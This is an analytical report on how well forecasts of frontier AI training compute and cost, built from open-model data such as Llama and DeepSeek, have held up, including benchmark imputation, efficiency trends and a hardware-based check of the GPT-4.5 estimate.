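# How forecasts of frontier AI training costs based on open-model data have fared

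## What was forecast, and which forecasts relied on open models?

Training a large AI model takes a vast number of multiplications and additions on specialized chips. The total, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the model's training compute. Models with more training compute tend to be more capable, and compute drives much of the cost. Regulators have also started to use it. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for identifying models that pose "systemic risks", and the research organization Epoch AI keeps a list of models it believes exceed it.

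Much of that list consists of estimates, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely publish how much compute they use to train their models. They mostly sell closed models, which customers can use only as a service. Forecasters have therefore turned to open models, such as Meta's Llama and those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer of an open model publishes its weights (the numbers, also called parameters, that the model learns in training), usually with enough detail to calculate the training compute. Forecasters have used open models to estimate the compute behind closed ones, and then projected how large and expensive the next generation would be.

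Calculating a model's training compute directly requires either its size and the amount of data it was trained on, or the number and type of chips and how long they ran. For closed models, neither set of facts is usually available. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), closed frontier developers do not disclose parameter counts, and the usual workaround, inferring size from a service's speed and price, is uncertain by a factor of two or more. Li instead tests a model on obscure facts and estimates its size from a line fitted to 93 open models, which is even less precise. Even for GPT-4, the most discussed closed model, the compute figure in Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, relies on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. Companies do disclose some details. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,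 wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, but declined to be more exact.

### Which computing counts

The final training run produces the released model. It includes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, and post-training, which tunes it to follow instructions or to reason. "Training compute" here means the compute used in that run. R&D compute is all the compute a company uses to develop models. It covers final training runs, experiments, synthetic data (training text generated by other models) and models that are never released.

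Before the main training run for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta trained a series of small models, using from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, to work out how large the flagship should be. Those runs count as R&D compute but not as part of the final training run. Each was tiny compared with the flagship's run, but at other companies exploratory work uses far more compute in total than the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Two figures for OpenAI's training spending can therefore differ tenfold and both be correct, if one covers all R&D compute and the other only final runs.

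The compute used in a model's final training run and the total used to develop it can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but its total development compute was probably larger.

### Calculating an open model's compute

For a language model the standard rule is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

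A token is a word or part of a word. When the model processes a token in the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation, or four more operations. The total is therefore about six operations per parameter for each token. If the developer trains on the same data several times, its tokens count each time.

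In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so the rule uses the number of active parameters rather than the total. Using the total would overstate the compute, often several times over.

Llama 3.1 405B needs no such correction, because it is a dense model: every parameter works on every token. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, so

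6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same total, but it may well have done the same multiplication, which would make the agreement weaker evidence. Meta's hardware figures provide a more useful check. It used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips and measured about 400 trillion operations per second on each during the main phase. At that pace, the full cluster would need to run without interruption for about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is a plausible length for such a run.

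### Turning FLOP into dollars

Converting compute to money takes three more numbers: the chip's peak speed, the share of that peak which the run achieves (its utilization), and the price of an hour on one chip. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

NVIDIA gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43%. At 40%, one chip performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour (3,600 seconds), so Llama 3.1 405B needed about 26.7 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, at which the run would cost between $40 million and $80 million.

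Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for this model in its model card, the fact sheet released with it. That is about 16% more than the formula gives. Stoppages could explain most of the gap. Meta wrote that its cluster spent a little over 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, and adjusting for the lost time raises the formula's estimate to just under 30 million.

Converting FLOP to cost is much less precise for a closed model, because nobody outside the company knows the utilization. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35% for the pre-training runs of two Chinese companies, which used a chip with slower memory and connections. When that range is combined with the range of prices, the highest cost estimate is almost five times the lowest for the same number of operations. Converting a company's remark about cost into FLOP is just as imprecise.

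The sum above gives a cloud cost, which is what the run would have cost if the developer had rented every chip-hour. Large developers mostly own their chips or lease them on private terms, so Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) prefer an amortized cost in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. This is the value that the chips, servers and networking lose during the run, plus the cost of energy. To estimate the lost value, they start from the purchase price and assume that the equipment loses about 28% of its value in a year as better hardware arrives. Their cloud costs were about twice as high as their amortized costs on average.

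Neither figure is what a company must pay up front. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortized cost of $40 million, against $800 million to buy the hardware. Both figures also leave out salaries. For the four models whose full development cost they estimated, research staff made up 29 to 49% of the total, including equity. A forecast that "training will cost a billion dollars" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which of these costs it covers.

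### Estimates of released models and projections of future ones

People tend to use "forecast" for both projections and after-release estimates. Only projections can show foresight, because they are made before the model or the year in question arrives. After-release estimates concern models that are already out.

Most of the figures that analysts have derived from open models are estimates made after release. Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 is typical. It comes from benchmark imputation, which estimates a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known, so Epoch AI could make it only once GPT-4.5 had benchmark scores. Epoch AI used the same method to estimate 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude Opus 4, it compared the model with Anthropic's earlier models and with rival models of the same generation to reach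 an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which it labels speculative. It gave no specific estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro but judged that the model probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

These estimates still matter to forecasting because projections start from them. The clearest case is Erdil (2024), *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, which combines data on open models with estimates for closed ones. Erdil first notes that two open models, Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 70B (70 billion), outperformed the original GPT-4, which he puts at 1.8 trillion. He then uses the speed and price of the closed services to estimate about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, a figure he thinks could easily be off by a factor of two, and about 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

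Erdil then argues that some causes of the shrinkage, such as a revised view of the best balance between model size and data, could shrink models only once. He therefore gives about 80% odds that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and about 60% that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. The compute rule uses both parameter count and the amount of training data, so even a correct forecast of size would not be enough to predict compute. Erdil notes that developers had been raising compute by training smaller models on more text.

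Other projections mix data from open and closed models more thoroughly. Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models and extended it from GPT-4 to project a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027. Costs on that trend double about every nine months, so if the starting figure was half the true cost, the projected date would be about nine months too late. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, then uses the historical pattern to estimate how the other models are distributed below it. That pattern comes from a database of notable open and closed models, and some of its compute figures are estimates.

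The forecasts that relied most on an open model were also the vaguest. In January 2025, DeepSeek's low reported training cost set off a sell-off that erased nearly $600 billion of Nvidia's market value in a day, as Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune. Investors published no compute figure, but the sell-off suggested that they expected AI companies to need fewer chips. Analysts at the investment bank Raymond James drew a milder conclusion, that Stargate, the $500 billion data-center project of OpenAI and its partners, might extend its focus to research on training efficiency (Fortune, 2025).

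A few forecasts did not rely on open models and serve as a comparison. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, based its projections on chip production and corporate spending. Amodei spoke as an industry insider. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 also makes a projection about GPT-6, based mainly on OpenAI's growing stock of chips and the limits of scaling post-training alone.

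| Who and when | What they estimated or predicted | Kind | Reliance on open-model data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, mid-2025 | GPT-4.5: 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 3.6 × 10²⁵ | After-release estimate | Wholly |
| Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP; Gemini 2.0 Pro: above 10²⁵ | After-release estimate | Partly |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | Largest run passes $1 billion (amortized) by the start of 2027 | Projection | Partly |
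| Erdil, December 2024 | 80% odds that most next-generation models exceed GPT-4's parameter count | Projection | Partly |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | About 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, over 200 by 2030 | Projection | Partly |
| Investors and Raymond James, January 2025 (Kahn; Fortune) | Cheaper training means fewer chips, or more work on efficiency | Projection, partly implied | Wholly (DeepSeek) |
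| Amodei, 2024 (as cited by Cottier and colleagues) | Close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024 | Projection | Not at all |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans, most likely in 2026–2027, takes millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars | Projection | Not at all |
| Dean, April 2025 | The leading AI company's compute grows 40-fold by December 2027 | Projection | Not at all |
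| Epoch AI, September 2025 | GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5; GPT-6 will probably use more | Estimate and projection | Not at all |

### The scoring rule

The score for a numerical forecast is an error factor, the ratio between the estimate and the best later figure. An error factor of 2x means the estimate was either double or half that figure. Yes-or-no forecasts, like the one about GPT-6, are either right or wrong, but judging Erdil's should also take some account of the odds he stated.

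How well a forecast has fared also depends on the margin of error the forecaster gave it. Epoch AI gives the entries in its database 90% ranges: within 3x for estimates it labels "confident", 10x for "likely" and 31x for "speculative". A speculative estimate that turns out to be five times too high is still within its range, but it was not very useful.

An error factor is reliable only if the later figure used to calculate it is reliable. A developer's own FLOP count would be strong evidence, and a remark about cost is much weaker. For example, Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic's comment that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". The top of that range is about nine times the bottom, so the comment can't be used to tell an excellent estimate from a mediocre one.

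A disclosure also cannot confirm an estimate that someone built from it. Epoch AI based its central figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on that same comment, so agreement between the two is not evidence that the figure is accurate. The estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, has the same limitation because it draws on what xAI and Musk said about the training run. Testing either figure requires evidence that the estimator did not use.

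## How is a closed model's compute estimated from open models?

Benchmark imputation estimates a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores, which anyone can measure even when the developer keeps the model's size and hardware private. Epoch AI compared these scores with those of mostly open models for which it already had compute figures.

### From test scores to compute

Epoch AI starts by collecting scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and BigCodeBench (programming). It needs scores for both the closed models and reference models of known compute, such as Llama 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4. Mistral Large is also a reference model, but its compute is less certain because Epoch AI estimated it from a reported training cost and a cloud provider's rental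 price.

For each benchmark, Epoch AI then fits an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the reference models' scores. Small models get almost everything wrong, scores climb through a middle range, and they flatten out near 100%. In its simplest form the curve is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (log C − b)))

where C is training compute, b is the value of log C at which a model scores 50%, and a sets how steeply scores rise. To estimate a closed model, Epoch AI reads the curve backwards, from score to compute:

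log C = b + (1 ÷ a) × ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

Epoch AI makes a separate estimate from each benchmark and takes the median, so one unusual result has little influence. When it also has some information about the developer's hardware, it combines that with the benchmark estimate, as it did for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

Inferring compute from a benchmark score magnifies small differences in scores. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a similar relationship to 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They found that ten times more compute adds about 0.79 to the last term of the formula above, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). At that rate, raising a score from 70% to 75% implies 2.1 times more compute, and raising it from 90% to 95% implies almost nine times more. A benchmark that the best models have nearly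 mastered is therefore a poor guide to their compute. Even in the middle range, a difference of a few points may have nothing to do with training because, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, scores depend heavily on how the tester words the prompt and what tools the model gets.

### Why Llama 3 sets the floor

Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute to the Llama 3 models alone. It then uses as references only the models of known compute that score above that curve. Older models needed more compute to reach a given score because training methods have since improved, so including them would inflate every estimate. Epoch AI judged that the closed models whose compute it wanted to estimate, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were probably more efficient than Llama 3.

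This is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves a stronger assumption in place. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) explains the concept of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. Benchmark scores follow effective compute, so the method in fact gives

imputed compute ≈ true compute × (closed model's efficiency ÷ reference models' efficiency)

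If a closed model is twice as efficient as the reference models, its estimated compute will be twice the true value. The floor removes only inefficient reference models. The estimate is accurate only if the closed model is about as efficient as the typical remaining model, not just more efficient than Llama 3.

Developers differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues compared models while controlling for compute and release period. They estimated that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times more efficiently than small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times more efficiently, a 26-fold gap between two companies that both publish weights. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th. These spreads probably exaggerate the problem for frontier models, because they come from a single benchmark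 and a sample with many small models, which developers can more easily tune by trial and error. Epoch AI's use of a median over several benchmarks should also smooth out some of the variation.

The same regression's coefficients for closed developers imply that OpenAI was about 2.2 times as efficient as Meta, and Anthropic about 1.8 times. These ratios are too uncertain to correct the imputed figures, because the statistical errors are larger than the differences. They also can't be used to check other estimates of compute, because they were themselves calculated from estimates. Mertens and colleagues had to take the compute of large closed models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which publishes estimates. Their dataset puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 60 times Epoch AI's number.

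### How the method did on open models

Epoch AI tested the method with leave-one-out cross-validation. It removed a model of known compute from the reference set, refitted the curves, estimated the model's compute from its scores and compared the estimate with the true value. In one round it removed the whole Llama 3 family.

| Held out | Model estimated | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Error factor |
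|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen2 | Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3 405B | Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5x too low |
| Llama 3 family | Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1x too low |
| Llama 3 family | Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2x too high |
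| Llama 3 family | Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2x too high |

Epoch AI reports a mean error of 2.2x, with a 90% interval of 1.1x to 5.0x, and calls such estimates "fairly speculative". The seven error factors in the table do average 2.2x, but they cover only six models from three developers, so the interval is rough.

The largest error, 4.6x, was for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model. The others in the table are dense. DeepSeek-V2 scored much better than a typical reference model with the same compute, so the method overestimated its compute. Outsiders suspect that several leading closed models also use a mixture of experts. If they are right, the 4.6x error may be more relevant to those models than the average error, though it is only one case.

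Removing the whole Llama 3 family is the closest the test comes to the real task, because the reference set usually has no models from the same family as a closed model. In that round, the method ranked the three Llama 3 models correctly but got the differences in compute between them wrong. It estimated that the 405B model used 2.3 times as much compute as the 70B model, when the true ratio was 6. Two estimates can therefore both be within the usual margin of error and still give a badly wrong picture of how much a company scaled up compute from one model to the next.

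Llama 3 405B was the only model in the test trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as the most interesting closed models were. The method's estimates for it were fairly accurate, off by 1.5x in one round and 1.2x in the other. Epoch AI's compute figure for GPT-4.5 is higher than that of any model in the test, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the curves are at that level.

All six models are open, so the test measures how well open models predict other open models. It does not include the error from applying the estimate to a closed developer with its own data and methods. That error could be small, but showing this would require a closed developer's own compute figures or evidence equally independent of the scores. The 2.2x average is best read as the error to expect if closed developers resemble open ones.

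### Which way the errors run

The most predictable error is overestimating the compute of a model released after its reference models, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a closed model released seven months after its reference models will appear to have used 1.9 times its true compute. If efficiency improves 10x a year, it will appear to have used 3.8 times its true compute.

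Epoch AI said it did not impute a value for Gemini 2.0 Pro because of this bias, as the model had come out later than the models for which it did impute values. But it imputed a value for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month, February 2025, so the same upward bias should apply to that estimate.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also pushes estimates up, because the small model gains some of the larger model's ability without the compute that produced it. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Synthetic data can have a similar effect, as can training aimed at the benchmarks themselves, which raises scores more than general ability.

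The opposite error, an estimate that is too low, occurs when a model scores poorly for its compute, because imputation gives it the same estimate as an efficient model that used less. The developer may have used weaker data, or made up for less efficient methods with a bigger run. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was slightly too low when that model alone was held out. GPT-4.5 could be another case, since Mertens and colleagues found it inefficient by OpenAI's standards, but this is weak evidence because it depends on the very high compute figure they assumed. For any one closed model, the upward and downward errors may partly cancel, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

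The choice of benchmarks can raise or lower a compute estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and looked for models that didn't fit it. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests image understanding. Several Gemini models had the reverse pattern. A compute estimate for Claude based mostly on coding tests would therefore be higher than one for the same training run based on image tests.

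#### Why Epoch AI left out reasoning models

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through many intermediate steps before answering. This uses much more compute at inference, when the model is running, and raises scores on difficult questions. Epoch AI did not apply benchmark imputation to these models because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, can answer with or without extended reasoning. A commenter on Scher (2025), *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, noted that the model scored 50 with reasoning and 41 without on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. These scores would imply two different amounts of training compute for the same model.

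Imputing a reasoning model's compute from its scores on GPQA or MATH, a mathematics benchmark, would overstate it about tenfold. In an August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg found that the gain from reasoning models on each of these benchmarks was equivalent to roughly 10x more training compute. They also found that on some benchmarks reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

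The method is much less useful because it leaves out reasoning models, which make up most of the leading models released after early 2025. Epoch AI gave no compute figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It judged only that each had probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP, because each was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and because the companies had enough chips.

### How fast does efficiency improve?

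The efficiency trend is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Forecasters need a figure for it to correct an imputed value for its age and to project what today's performance will cost in two years. Published measurements range from less than 2x to about 60x a year, partly because researchers measure different things.

The usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in a text. They then fitted the equation

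loss = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−qt)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The other letters are constants that the fit determines. The two fractions describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow, while p and q capture how much it falls each year even if neither does. From these the researchers calculated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a fall of 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x.

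The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2x to 6x a year, citing a study from 2024. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, so their trend leaves out gains from post-training. Algorithms also improved as training runs grew in their data, which makes the two effects hard to separate. They also assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given time, which Ho has since called "clearly false". According to Epoch AI, a later calculation with updated data kept the central estimate of 3x but widened the interval to between 1.5x and 64x.

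Ho and Denain's group made a newer estimate with their combined capability scale. They assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and measured the slope within three families: the original Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They then asked how much more capable frontier models became each year beyond what their extra compute explained. The answer was 0.297 points on their scale. Dividing by the average slope of 0.168 and taking the exponential gives

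e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

or a sixfold fall in compute a year. The result depends heavily on the slope. With the Llama 2 slope, the trend is 4x a year; with the Llama 3.1 slope, it is 20x. This estimate thus shares a weakness with benchmark imputation: both use Meta's open models to judge how much compute matters for everyone else's.

Scher measured what he calls catch-up progress by finding the first model to reach each score on the Artificial Analysis index and tracking how quickly others matched it with less compute. From 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match a score fell by a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of close to 60x, although the rate for individual scores ranged from about 2x to 30,000x. A critic argued that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, but withdrew the claim after Scher removed them and the weighted average fell only to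 44x while the median stayed at 16x. The lack of closed models in the data is harder to fix. If OpenAI's o1 reached Grok-3's score earlier and with less compute, as Scher thinks plausible, then measuring from Grok-3 overstates how fast the compute needed for that score fell.

Algorithmic progress can also be estimated from prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition. It then looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this alongside the eight-month halving time and Amodei's guess of about 4x a year. The three figures are close, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the first describes the cost of running models,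 the second describes pre-training up to 2023, and the third is an insider's overall impression.

Experiments give lower estimates. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations and found that most of the innovations saved little compute. The main exception was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and its benefit grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimate that this switch and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

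If they are right, a single yearly rate is misleading, because a large training run may gain far more from the same innovation than a small one does. Corrections based on small open models could then be too small for a frontier model. The evidence is still thin, because the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³. A follow-up, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, found a gain of only about 1.6x a year with data and model size held fixed. That figure excludes improvements in data, which Epoch AI considers a major source of recent gains.

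| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Algorithms only, with data and model size fixed | 1.6x | None |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3x | 1.8x–6.3x, later 1.5x–64x |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running costs of open models, adjusted for hardware | About 3x | None |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability of frontier models | 6x | 1x–50x |
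| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10x | 2x–50x |
| Scher | Catching up with a given score, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | 2x–200x around an overall guess of 20x |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most recent attempt to combine such figures. Tadepalli pooled four estimates, giving most weight to the cost of running models, and arrived at about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x, while noting that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. For correcting an estimate of training compute, 3x is a defensible low value, but it probably misses much of the gain from post-training.

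The estimate depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance is assumed to fall. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the requirement for matching its performance falls 3x a year, then after two years it is 9 times lower, or 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 4x a year, it is 16 times lower, or 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These two projections differ by a factor of 1.8, which is less than the average error of benchmark imputation. At 10x a year, however, the projection is 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 11 times lower than at 3x.

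Even modest differences in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress matter a lot over longer periods. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* report, which forecast when human-level AI would arrive, assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares this assumption with Epoch AI's later estimate of 3x a year and identifies the low rate as the main reason the forecast date was too late. If Epoch's estimate is right, using Cotra's rate would overestimate the compute needed for a given level of performance about 65-fold after five years.

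## How close were the estimates for GPT-4.5, Claude and Gemini 2?

Epoch AI published a figure or a lower limit for each of these models. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 was probably about four times too low. Its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits the little that Anthropic has disclosed. The others can't be tested, either because Epoch AI based its figure on the company's own statement or because the company has disclosed too little.

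| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Best other evidence | Verdict | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | About 2.6 × 10²⁶, from cluster size and running time | About 4x too low (range 2x to 9x) | Moderate; independent of the test scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | "A few $10M's", or roughly 1.4 to 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Consistent; perhaps up to 2.5x too high | First-hand but vague; probably independent |
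| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Below 10²⁶; "a few tens of millions of dollars" | No score | First-hand but vague; not independent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | None | No score | None |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | None | No score | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Above 10²⁵ | Types of chip, without numbers | No score; probably right | First-hand but incomplete |

### GPT-4.5

The figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP came from GPT-4.5's test scores. When Epoch AI later worked out how OpenAI had spent its 2024 computing budget, it estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 from hardware instead, explaining that it had more evidence about the cluster and the length of the training run than about the number of operations.

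Epoch AI estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. It assumed that OpenAI used Microsoft's data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and drew on its own analysis of satellite images and an outside estimate of the site. It also estimated that the training run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024, and that each chip cost $1.50 to $3 per hour. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so Epoch AI gave the true value an 80% chance of falling within it.

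These ranges are enough for a rough count of operations. Since the top of each range is a multiple of the bottom, a sensible midpoint is the geometric mean, the square root of the two ends multiplied together. That gives about 63,200 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour:

63,200 chips × 122 days × 24 hours ≈ 185 million chip-hours

185 million × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

185 million × (1.42 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

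The last line assumes 40% utilization, close to what Meta measured for Llama 3.1 405B. The imputed figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is about a quarter of the result. That much compute would take 45 million chip-hours and cost about $95 million at the same price per chip-hour, so the costs differ by the same factor.

| Cluster and duration | Chip-hours | FLOP at 40% utilization | Error of the imputed figure |
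|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 chips for 90 days | 86 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.9x too low |
| Midpoint | 185 million | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.1x too low |
| 100,000 chips for 165 days | 396 million | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 8.8x too low |

The first and last rows are unlikely because each combines two extreme values. If cluster size and duration vary independently, the 80% range narrows to 1.5–4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the imputed figure is too low by a factor of 2.4 to 7.

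Utilization is the weakest part of the calculation, because OpenAI has not disclosed it. At 30%, the midpoint falls to 2.0 × 10²⁶ and the error to 3.1x. For the imputed figure to be right, utilization at the midpoint would have to be about 10%. Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, it would have to be 21%, about half what Meta achieved. Utilization could have been that low for part of the run. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a video of OpenAI staff discussing the training, one speaker recalled that the projected finish was at one point about two years away, until the team fixed several faults and greatly sped up the run. An average of 10% over the whole run is much less plausible.

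Other unknowns could raise the total. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in the same video that the company had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. If some of those were outside Goodyear, a count based on that site could be too low. The H100 also runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here, so a run that relied heavily on 8-bit could have performed up to twice as many operations in the same time.

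#### OpenAI's own statements

OpenAI has not published a FLOP count for GPT-4.5. In its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), it called GPT-4.5 its largest model for chat and wrote that novel capabilities come "with every new order of magnitude of compute", which suggests that the model used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a tenfold increase would give 2.1 × 10²⁶, close to the hardware midpoint. The imputed figure is only three times GPT-4's.

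OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, was less clear about what had grown tenfold. In a launch-day interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, he placed GPT-4.5 at the "next order of magnitude", but he explained OpenAI's model naming in terms of both more compute and better efficiency. If the tenfold gain is the product of the two, about three times more compute and slightly more than three times better efficiency would be enough, and the imputed figure would be correct.

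Tootoonchian linked the increase more directly to hardware, describing the need for several clusters as part of "aiming for another 10x jump". Another remark in the video was that OpenAI treats each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold increase, which would make a half step about tenfold. Together, the statements favor the hardware figure but would not be enough to establish it alone.

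#### Has Epoch AI changed its estimate?

Epoch AI has not formally revised the imputed number for GPT-4.5, which was still 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of November 2026. But its other work implies a much larger run. Its September 2025 article on GPT-5 used $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pre-training, and a note added that Epoch AI expected the true cost to be slightly below the roughly $500 million of xAI's Grok 4. At $2.12 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, $200 million would buy 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million would buy 3.4 × 10²⁶. These figures don't add much support to the cluster calculation, though, because Epoch AI probably drew on the same evidence for all of them.

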